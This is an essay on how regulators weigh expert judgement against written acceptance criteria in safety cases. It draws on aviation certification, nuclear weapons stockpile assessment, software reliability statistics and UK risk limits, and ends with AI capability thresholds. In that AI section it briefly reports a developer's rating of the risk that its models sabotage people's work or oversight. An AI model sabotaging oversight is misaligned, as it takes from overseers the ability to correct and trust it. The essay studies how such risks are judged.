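# Expert judgement and explicit criteria in certifying safety cases

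## What to write down and what to leave to expert judgement

A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before anyone reads one, the people running the approval process have to decide which questions to settle with written rules, leaving the assessor only to check compliance, and which to leave to the assessor's expertise. Applying a rule produces the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong for the system being assessed. An expert can take the particular system into account, but may judge it differently a month later, and for reasons that nobody else can inspect.

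Written criteria are hard to separate from expert judgement, because applying a rule can itself take judgement. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new jet engine, testers have to show that the engine can swallow birds. They run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at takeoff or landing. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, a sociological study of how the FAA approves aircraft designs, Downer (2009) found that this test involves a good deal of judgement. The bird has to strike the engine where it is most vulnerable, and experts have to decide where that is. The weak point is usually the leading edge of a fan blade, but on some designs it is the blade's root, its tip or the way it twists. The speed is also disputed. Airliners may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so critics want the test run at 250.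 The FAA answers that 200 knots is harsher, because the blade then takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle, but the Air Line Pilots Association doubts this.

The exact number in the rule therefore rests on a contested judgement that somebody made when drafting it. Experts will exercise judgement at some point on most questions. The designer of an approval process chooses whether they do so once, in advance and in public, or again for each system.

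### The argument for tacit judgement

Tacit judgement is expert judgement whose grounds the expert cannot fully put into words. The argument for giving it a place in approval runs roughly as follows:

1. A competent assessor knows things about whether a system is safe that nobody has put fully into words, and some that perhaps nobody can.
2. A written criterion can use only what its drafters had managed to put into words when they wrote it.
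3. So a system can satisfy every written criterion and still be unsafe in a way that a competent assessor would have noticed.
4. An approval process should use whatever knowledge it can get about whether the system is safe.
5. Therefore approval should rest in part on the tacit judgement of competent assessors.

Premise 1 goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we know more than we can tell. Most people can ride a bicycle but cannot say how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory science. He argued that experiments depend on skills that pass from person to person, so a written method may not be enough to repeat one. Scientists can then disagree about whether a failed repetition was done competently. An assessor reading a test report in a safety case has a similar problem, because they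 have to judge from a written account whether the test was done competently.

The most detailed evidence is in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reports interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons designers relied on judgement even though the physics is well established and their simulation programs ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. They said that the programs left out major pieces of physics, that they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the bomb's measured yield came within 25 per cent of it, and that a program sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. They therefore had to judge which parts of the program to trust, and how ageing, temperature or a quirk of manufacture would affect a weapon. One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook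 but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training, working alongside older designers who had seen many tests.

This bears on approval because someone also has to certify that the weapons in the arsenal are safe and reliable. MacKenzie expected that a ban on nuclear tests would force certifiers to rely much more on explicit knowledge, above all on simulation, and he found that many designers were apprehensive about this.

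The weapons designers had an interest in saying that their skill could not be written down, because a test ban threatened their jobs and the claim was an argument against one. MacKenzie concedes this, and Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that disputes over what such tacit knowledge contains, and how much it matters, parallel the social interests of the disputants. The history of other countries' programmes is better evidence, since it does not depend on the designers' word. By 1991 Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published knowledge and a great deal of specialised Western equipment, but it still had no bomb, partly because of an Israeli air raid on its reactor and partly because it was short of skilled people. The Soviet and British teams began by trying to reproduce an American design and ended up reinventing much of it. But this evidence is about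 building a device, and an assessor only has to judge one. Someone who could never build a bridge may still be able to use a checklist that catches most of the bad ones.

Premises 2 and 3 require less philosophical argument. People write rules for the systems they have seen, but engineers then build different ones. Aircraft makers have moved from metal towards composite structures and now use software for safety-critical functions. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency's staff did not understand Boeing's new flight management system for the 747-400 well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements, let alone verify compliance with them. Anyone drafting criteria for an advanced AI model today is in a similar position, with a shorter history to draw on. Explicit rules also encourage people to comply with the letter of a rule without serving its purpose. A manufacturer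 that knows the weight and speed of the bird used in a bird-strike test can strengthen its engine blades against exactly that bird. Downer reports that people inside the aviation industry mostly take it for granted that a dangerous aircraft could pass all the tests and comply with all the standards.

The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is weak. Premise 4 is about knowledge, but specialists who are convinced that a system is safe will feel that they know it is, whether or not they do, and nothing in the argument so far helps an outsider tell the difference.

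### Judging the engineers instead of the machine

Downer describes how the FAA handles this difficulty. Its staff cannot get close enough to every system on a modern airliner to judge it well, so the agency leaves most of the detailed checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. On his account, FAA staff mainly assess those engineers, judging who is competent, who is diligent, and who would report a problem even when keeping quiet would be better for their career. Downer calls this second-order regulation, in which the agency answers a social question in place of a technical one it cannot answer.

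The swap depends on a distinction that Collins drew with Robert Evans between contributory expertise, which a person needs to take part in technical work, and interactional expertise, which a person needs to talk sensibly with those who do it. An FAA official with only interactional expertise could not design a flight computer, but deals constantly with people who can, and picks up their gossip, their opinions of one another and their private doubts. If engineers whose views carry weight are seriously worried about a design, the official will probably hear of it. Regulators elsewhere work similarly. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence described organisations with some pockets fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". A regulator in the oil industry asked contractors not to change key people without consulting the agency first. In 1998 a committee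 of the US National Research Council recommended the method, advising the FAA to have its engineers focus more on the quality of manufacturers' design teams and processes and less on finding faults in particular designs.

As a description this is persuasive. As a defence of tacit judgement it has two holes.

Insiders share blind spots. Campaigners for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats point out that about 80 per cent of US airline accidents are survivable, meaning that the impact does not exceed what a human body can bear. By some estimates, fire, smoke or toxic fumes cause three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents. But the aviation community has long thought of a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, so a regulator who relies on that community to raise doubts will not hear doubts about whether people could survive a crash.

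The other problem is that some of the success credited to the FAA's judgement of people may come from flying experience. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that we can "know" jetliners but not reactors largely because of such experience. Airliner designs change slowly and fly in enormous numbers, so years of service expose mistaken assessments and engineers correct them. There are too few reactors to provide comparable experience. If he is right, a regulator of a few novel machines could copy the FAA's methods exactly and not get its results.

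### The argument for written rules

The opposing case starts with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which collected about 20 studies comparing experts' forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a later analysis of 136 such studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the remaining 65.

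Much of experts' error comes from inconsistency. People often reach different conclusions when given the same case file twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, estimating how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and tested both the model and the clinician on new cases. The model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It added no knowledge to the clinician's own policy, but applied that policy the same way every time.

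Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A "proper" linear model adds up the relevant factors using weights that a statistician has fitted to past outcomes. Dawes argued that "improper" models, whose weights are equal or chosen by intuition, also outperform clinicians. On this view, experts are good at knowing which factors matter but worse than a formula at combining them. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that in high-stakes cases experts would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

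Kahneman and Klein list what an organisation needs before it can replace judgement with a formula: confidence that it has the right variables, a reliable and measurable outcome to predict, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions stable enough that the formula will not soon be obsolete. A regulator of personal loans has all of these, but a regulator assessing safety cases for new reactor designs lacks at least the body of similar cases, and can hardly measure the outcome that matters, because almost none of the reactors will ever have a major accident.

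This objection applies less to Goldberg's result than to Meehl's. Goldberg built his models from the clinicians' verdicts alone and needed the patients' true diagnoses only to compare the models' accuracy with the clinicians'. An agency could likewise write down how its best assessors weigh the usual considerations and require every assessor to use the same weights, without any accident data. This would make verdicts more consistent, which is useful if two assessors would otherwise reach different verdicts on the same case. It would not correct poor weights, and an agency that handles six cases a year has far too few verdicts to estimate any assessor's weights.

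Rules also have advantages unrelated to accuracy. A duty-holder, the organisation that builds or operates the system, deserves a better reason for a refusal than that something felt wrong. If the refusal rests on a rule, the duty-holder can dispute the evidence or the reading of the rule, and an auditor can check years later whether the assessor applied it. After an accident, investigators can find the criterion that the faulty system met and amend it to protect later systems. If the approval rested on one person's unrecorded impression, they have little to correct beyond that person's judgement. MacKenzie points out that explicit knowledge survives in documents, while tacit knowledge can die out with its last practitioners. This supports the importance of skilled people, and it also gives an agency an excellent reason to write down as much of their knowledge as it can before they retire.

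Discretion also makes regulatory capture easier. Capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it, often because the agency depends on the industry for information. "The industry, they really own the FAA," says a veteran of the agency whom Downer quotes. When regulators rely on discretion, outsiders cannot easily tell a favour from an honest judgement. Official reviews of the FAA have argued that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does. Accidents can certainly hurt a manufacturer. A string of them in the 1970s and 1980s destroyed public confidence in the DC-10, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible up to a point, but a company whose survival depends on a new design also has strong reasons to get it approved quickly, and certification would be unnecessary if self-interest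 were enough to ensure safety.

Defenders of judgement can rightly reply that a manufacturer can also skew written rules, because an agency that depends on the manufacturer's knowledge to assess a system depends on the same knowledge to write the rule. But a rival, a trade union or a journalist can read a written rule and object to it, as the pilots' association did over the speed of the bird, whereas they cannot object to a hunch they never see.

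### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein for showing how well it can work among fire commanders and others who decide under pressure. They expected to disagree but largely agreed. They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

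The first condition is a regular environment, with valid cues to what will happen, even if the expert cannot name them. Buildings about to collapse in a fire probably give early signs, but share prices do not, because traders would already have acted on them. The second is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Where either condition fails, experts still have intuitions, which feel the same to them as reliable ones. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of insight persisted. An assessor's confidence is therefore poor evidence of skill, and an outsider does better to ask what the assessor has had the chance to learn.

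The weapons designers do fairly well by this standard, at least for the period when testing was allowed. They made numerical predictions, exploded the device and compared the results. This gave them real feedback, though it was expensive and incomplete, since a test showed the overall result but seldom the detail of what happened inside the device. Their worry about a test ban therefore has some substance, because designers who have never seen a prediction fail may know the language of expert judgement but lack the training behind it.

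An assessor's track record is weak evidence of how well they judge the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose an assessor approves twenty systems in a career, each runs for twenty years, and the criterion allows one catastrophic failure in 10,000 years of operation. If every system just meets the criterion, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in those 400 system-years is about 96 per cent. If the assessor has been ten times too lenient, so that the true rate is one in 1,000 years, the chance is still about 67 per cent. A clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for the sound assessor as for the lenient one. Refusals provide even less evidence, because nobody can observe whether a system that never runs would have caused a catastrophe. The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander have raised similar doubts about experts' numerical estimates of risk.

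Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A milder version of this problem occurs in safety work when a system runs with a thin margin and nothing happens, because the people around it take each uneventful run as evidence that the margin was ample.

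Rule-writers get as little feedback on very rare events as experts do, so a numerical threshold for a once-in-10,000-years event has no better track record than an expert's hunch about it. The advantage of the threshold is that other people can see it, argue with it and change it.

Experts can also be skilled at some tasks in their field and poor at others. Accountants who are good at checking receivables may be poor at spotting fraud. An engineer may have had quick feedback on many judgements about cracks in welds and none on judgements about the loss of a whole plant, and neither the engineer nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends. This is a reason to ask assessors narrow questions in areas where they have had such feedback, and to distrust any overall verdict that rests on seniority. For entirely predictable questions, such as whether the duty-holder ran every test on the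 list, Kahneman and Klein would use a mechanical procedure, because people's attention lapses.

Defenders of expert judgement can point out that formulas beat people mainly where the cues are weak, and that studies in Meehl's tradition have not found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. They can also point out that real experts are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar category, which is when a rule written for the familiar categories will fail. Noticing this may be the most valuable thing an assessor does when the system is novel.

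Supporters of explicit criteria can cite the example of a neonatal intensive care unit. Its nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of the cues they had used. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. So "cannot be put into words" sometimes means that nobody has yet asked in the right way, and premise 1 is weaker than it sounds. Asking does not always work, as the weapons designer's abandoned textbook shows. An agency can reasonably keep working to record tacit knowledge by interviewing its best assessors about specific cases, while accepting that some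 of it will remain unwritten.

### Three workable mixtures

Most approval processes will want both rules and judgement, and they can join them in several ways, each at a price.

An agency can let a rule decide by default and allow the assessor to depart from it, provided the assessor records the departure and the reason. The log of exceptions then shows where the rule no longer suits the technology, since ten exceptions to one clause probably mean that the clause needs rewriting. But every exception brings back some of the variation between assessors that the rule was meant to remove, and duty-holders will learn to argue for exceptions. The agency can limit these problems by making it easy to refuse a system that meets the rule and hard to approve one that doesn't, though this will delay some safe systems. An assessor who nearly always follows the rule may also stop looking for cases where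 it gives the wrong answer. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people who supervise an algorithm become passive.

Alternatively, the assessor can decide freely and give written reasons, which the duty-holder can appeal against and later investigators can learn from. This weakens the tacit part of the judgement, which was the reason for asking an expert. People are poor at explaining their own decisions, so the written reasons may be an acceptable explanation composed afterwards. Worse, an assessor who feels a strong unease but can't explain it will feel pressure to approve, because approval is easier to justify on paper. One remedy is to let an unexplained concern justify looking further, but never refusal. Another is Klein's premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then each read out a reason,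 beginning with the leader. Assessors could do the same for a system they are about to approve. The exercise gets half-formed doubts onto paper before the group has committed itself, while it is still easy to object.

The last arrangement uses the rule only to decide which cases go to experts. American weapons plants handled damaged parts this way. Some of the thousands of components in a warhead always got nicked or scratched. Most of the marks were harmless but a few were not, and discarding or fully testing every marked part would have cost far too much. So the plant sent a report on each one to the weapons laboratories, where designers judged whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s, MacKenzie reports, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California were handling 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Plant workers could spot scratches without special insight,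 so the designers needed to use their scarce judgement only on parts that might have a serious defect.

A trigger does not reduce any variation between the designers' verdicts. It also has to be set at the right level, because one that is too sensitive sends the experts many trivial reports and one that is not sensitive enough sends them too few. A more serious problem is that a trigger misses whatever its drafters did not think of. If the trigger is a scratch, a flaw that leaves no scratch produces no report, and the person best able to recognise it never sees the part. An agency that relies on triggers therefore also needs to let anyone working on the system send a case to the experts without showing that a rule requires it.

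## Setting the acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a condition, written down before the review, that a safety case must meet to be approved. Regulators write four main kinds: rules for what the developer must do, limits on the remaining risk, goals that leave the means open, and standards for the argument itself. Many regimes mix them. For example, the developers of an airliner's flight-control software must carry out a list of prescribed activities, while the aircraft as a whole must meet a numerical limit on risk.

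### Prescribed activities

The best-known list for aircraft software is DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Engineers first work out how a software failure could affect the aircraft, then use that to assign the software to one of five levels. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing such software, lists them as follows.

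| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU aviation regulator EASA, DO-178C pairs its objectives with activities for achieving them and descriptions of the evidence, which gives an auditor something definite to look for. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, so an auditor can check the coverage report for conditions that no test exercised. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company may show compliance in some other way, but if it uses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable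 respects and can't choose only the objectives that are cheapest to meet.

An auditor cannot check how much the objectives improve safety. Rapita Systems lists a failure-rate target for each of the upper levels, at most 10⁻⁷ per hour (one in ten million) for hazardous failures at level B and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for catastrophic ones at level A. Moving from level B to level A therefore tightens the target a hundredfold but adds only two objectives, although more of the objectives then need an independent checker. The standard's drafters did not try to link the targets to the objectives. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces a passage in which they explain that they gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because they found no method whose results deserved confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,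 were more critical of the standard's previous edition. They read it as demanding a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. They add that there is little hard evidence on how well such recommended practices work.

### Limits on risk

Britain has the most fully worked-out limits on risk to people. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In response to a recommendation by the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a document in 1988 comparing nuclear risks with others. HSE later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

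*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) gives the criteria for tolerable risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". In between, it is tolerable only if the duty-holder has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under a separate criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it would happen more than once in 5,000 years. Later guidance tightens this limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so for 500 deaths it is once in 50,000 years.

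An auditor can check the arithmetic and, more usefully, whether the analyst compared the right things. Stanley and colleagues find that companies often compare the wrong ones. The limit for an individual covers every hazard that the person faces, so a company that compares one accident scenario with the whole limit allows far too much risk from that scenario. The individual limit also does not depend on how many people share the danger, but some companies divide it among them, so that a tolerable risk of 1 in 100,000 for one person becomes 1 in a million for each of ten.

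ALARP is harder to audit, because somebody has to judge when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The upper limits are also less strict than they appear. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of the revised British nuclear criteria, reports that the regulator turned several "limits" into "levels", which a duty-holder may exceed with an extremely robust ALARP argument. The lower figure can serve as a target. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor design, the UK EPR, compares its estimated risks with objectives that correspond to the broadly acceptable level.

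Aviation's best-known target is the 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour already mentioned. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that it is less strict than it can look. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and an airliner has many such systems.

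### How much testing a number needs

A reasonable target may still be one that nobody can show a system to have met. Suppose engineers call on a protective system *n* times and it never fails. If its true probability of failure on demand is *p*, the chance of so clean a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that *p* is below a given limit, the engineers need enough tests that a system exactly at the limit would come through only 1 per cent of the time:

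(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives *n* ≈ 4.6 / *p*

Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors. If 50 per cent confidence is enough, the number falls to about 7,000. At one test a minute, 46,000 tests take about a month. At Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the primary protection system to support a claim of 10⁻³.

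For software that runs continuously, the same formula applies with hours in place of demands. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 460 million failure-free hours as the requirement for 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing at the same confidence that software meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. The regulator has to decide before the aircraft carries passengers, but even a thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would take more than 1,200 years to accumulate those hours.

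Engineers have looked for ways round this, such as testing many copies at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough either, because the frequent ones appear first and the rest become steadily harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in some 5,000 years of running.

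A more promising idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a vote on their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, the probability that two fail together in a given hour is only about 10⁻¹⁰. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. And a developer cannot easily establish independence for a particular system. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of shared failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the rate that independence implies, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

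So most of the confidence has to come from somewhere other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show this by treating confidence as an observer's degree of belief. If an observer starts with no view about the software and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). The probability that it will last as long again is therefore one half. In another of their examples, someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with only a thousand hours of testing practically has to believe in the million hours before starting.

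A developer's good record provides little support for that prior belief. Suppose a company's method has produced ultra-reliable software ten times out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of the method. The chance that the eleventh product will also be ultra-reliable is then (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 11 in 12. A 1 in 12 chance of falling short is a poor basis for a claim about a one-in-a-billion risk. Even this calculation generously assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that somebody knows the first ten were successes.

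Even the figure of 46,000 tests depends on judgement. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the formula applies only if inputs occur in testing exactly as they will in use and the testers detect every failure. They describe a developer who had tried to avoid making some software depend on satellite navigation signals, and who assured the assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Faster computers now make it practical to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that it is then uncertain whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. For reasons like these, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important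 in such claims.

ONR deals with the problem by capping the claim at 10⁻⁴, which is also a judgement. It regards this as the best figure that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and it tells inspectors to rely mainly on evidence of how engineers built and checked the software, with statistics in support. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, although other writers have cited them for one. They hold that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that is practical to collect. At Sizewell B the reactor's protection as a whole needed 10⁻⁷, which the designers reached by multiplying 10⁻³ for the computer-based primary system by 10⁻⁴ for a secondary system made of simple hardware. ONR does not think anyone has yet shown how to justify the same multiplication for two complex computer systems.

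Butler and Finelli think that regulators must either relax the numerical requirement to one that can be tested or give up measuring whether systems meet it, and they like neither option. Regulators could also keep the number as a requirement for designers, who can use it to decide where a backup is necessary, and admit that the approval rests on other evidence. This is defensible so long as nobody later claims that the system was shown to meet the number.

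### Margins measured against uncertainty

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon explosively since 1992, so its weapons laboratories have no new successes or failures to count. They assess the ageing stockpile partly through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Designers divide the explosion into stages and pick the quantities on which each stage depends. The first stage, for example, has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the gap between the energy the designers expect and the minimum needed. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off those two figures might be. If *M*/*U* is comfortably above 1, the margin exceeds the known uncertainty. A ratio near or below 1 is a reason to study the weapon further or to change it.

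Experts supply nearly everything that goes into this division. They choose the quantities, and a failure that none of them has thought of gets no ratio. They locate the minimum energy largely with simulations that they have adjusted to fit old tests. They also decide how large *U* is, including an allowance for physics that the programs leave out, which takes the same judgement that the designers MacKenzie interviewed found so hard to write down. The ratio also depends on how they combine the uncertainties. Suppose the margin is 10 units and two sources of uncertainty are 4 and 6 units. Added directly, they come to 10, for a ratio of 1. If the designers judge the two sources to be independent, they may instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 7.2 and a ratio of 1.4, though neither ratio is a probability that the weapon will work.

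The method is useful because a critic can ask why one uncertainty is 4 and not 8. But it requires a quantity that moves gradually towards a known point of failure, and software seldom has one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has grown too great.

### Open goals and standards for the argument

When neither a checklist nor a number is enough to decide whether a system is acceptable, a regulator can state the outcome it wants and require the duty-holder to argue that the system achieves it. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use the example of a cliff, where a prescriptive rule requires a one-metre rail along the edge and a goal-based rule requires that people be kept from falling over. ALARP is a goal of this kind because, as ONR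 explains, such duties usually depend on what is reasonable and let the duty-holder choose how to comply.

Penny and Eaton worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, and their main example is SW01, its rule for the software in air traffic control, which was then a draft. The organisation providing the service has to show that:

- it has identified the right safety requirements;
- the software satisfies them;
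- each requirement can be traced through to the finished software, and nothing else in there interferes with safety;
- all the evidence comes from a known version of the software.

The provider may follow DO-178C or another industry's standard, but compliance counts only as evidence towards these goals. An auditor can ask questions about behaviour, such as what evidence shows that the controllers' display updates within the required time.

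SW01 also contains criteria for the argument. The provider needs direct evidence about the software, such as test results, and backing evidence that the direct evidence is credible. There are five levels of rigour for the case, and the higher ones require a second, independent argument. An auditor can check whether the second argument exists and whether it draws on the same tests as the first, but an assessor must judge whether either is convincing. The drafters also wanted the level to reflect how novel the design was, how complicated the requirements were and how many subcontractors were involved. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but found no procedure suitable for a regulation, so under the published rule the provider proposes a level and the regulator accepts it.

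A minimum standard for any argument is a precisely stated claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes this its first requirement because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An assessor can therefore reject a claim as vague as "the software is reliable" before examining the evidence.

These kinds of criterion can partly substitute for one another. Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, draw on their experience of assessing digital instruments for British nuclear plants. If a manufacturer has lost the paperwork for a twenty-year-old instrument, or followed standards that have since changed, assessors can turn to tests, analysis of the program and the instrument's record in service. But the documents may instead be missing because the manufacturer never had an orderly process.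 If it did not keep track of versions, good test results are much weaker evidence, since nobody can be sure that the tested instrument contains the same program as the one going into the plant.

### Capability thresholds in AI

Developers of advanced AI have mostly used a different kind of criterion, the capability threshold. It describes something a model could do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer commits to having stronger safeguards in place once a model can do it. Like the levels of DO-178C, a capability threshold sets how much protection is needed but not how to judge whether the protection is good enough.

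The companies define some terms carefully and others hardly at all. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known threats. These definitions specify the scale of harm and the baseline, but whoever interprets the test results must decide what counts as "meaningful". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to harm "at severe scale", and a safety case from the company does not define "severe harm".

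Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a threshold that sounds easier to check. A model would reach it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But when Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. The respondents knew the job and the model well, but they also worked for the company whose model was under review, and the threshold did not specify how many of them would have had to disagree for the model to meet it.

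Verbal ratings of risk are even less precise. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging people's work or oversight as "very low, but not completely negligible", without giving a probability. It has since changed that rating. Britain's "broadly acceptable" would be equally vague without the one-in-a-million figure attached to it. A verbal rating can be the honest choice when nobody can defend a number, but readers then need to know what evidence would raise the rating to the next level.

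The companies can also change their own criteria. Under the 2025 versions, OpenAI's leadership decided on amendments after hearing from an internal safety group, and Anthropic's board decided in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An aircraft manufacturer cannot change the FAA's rules. ONR revises its criteria in public, and it published *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) as a draft for consultation.

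The developers can fairly argue that they wrote these thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the abilities in question, and that a badly drawn threshold ought to change. The timing of a revision matters more than the fact of it. A company that amends a threshold a year before training a model is improving a rule, but outsiders cannot tell an improvement from an excuse if the change comes in the week when the model's results arrive.

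### Choices for the person writing the criteria

Somebody drafting criteria for a new kind of system could take the decisions in this order.

1. **Decide what harm counts, how much of it is tolerable, and who has the authority to say so.** Engineers can estimate a risk, but they have no special standing to decide whether other people should bear it. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about relaxing a requirement that nobody can demonstrate, which they would treat openly as a social and political decision.

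2. **Give every number a unit and a scope.** The drafter has to say whether a limit applies per hour, per flight or per demand, and to one scenario or a whole site. Numerical criteria typically go wrong when an analyst compares the wrong quantity with the limit, or reaches the limit by way of generous assumptions that nobody examines because the result looks so exact.

3. **Work out what it would take to show compliance.** Dividing 4.6 by the proposed limit takes a few seconds. If the answer is 46,000 tests, the drafter can require them. If it is half a million years, the drafter can ask for a simple, independent backup so that less depends on the software, or keep the number as a design target and state what the approval will rest on instead.

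4. **Prescribe activities where the technology is settled, or where skipping a step would spoil the other evidence.** Keeping track of software versions passes the second test in almost any industry. Besides falling behind the technology, lists can end up preventing a company from using better methods. Penny and colleagues add that a company which has completed the list has discharged its legal duty, so that after an accident the blame falls on the regulator's list.

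5. **Set goals for what remains, and publish examples of arguments that would succeed.** Under goal-based rules, contractors tend to document how hard they tried instead of how the system behaves. Penny and colleagues trace this partly to a shortage of safety specialists and partly to companies that call them in after the design is finished. A drafter can require an outline of the argument while the design can still change.

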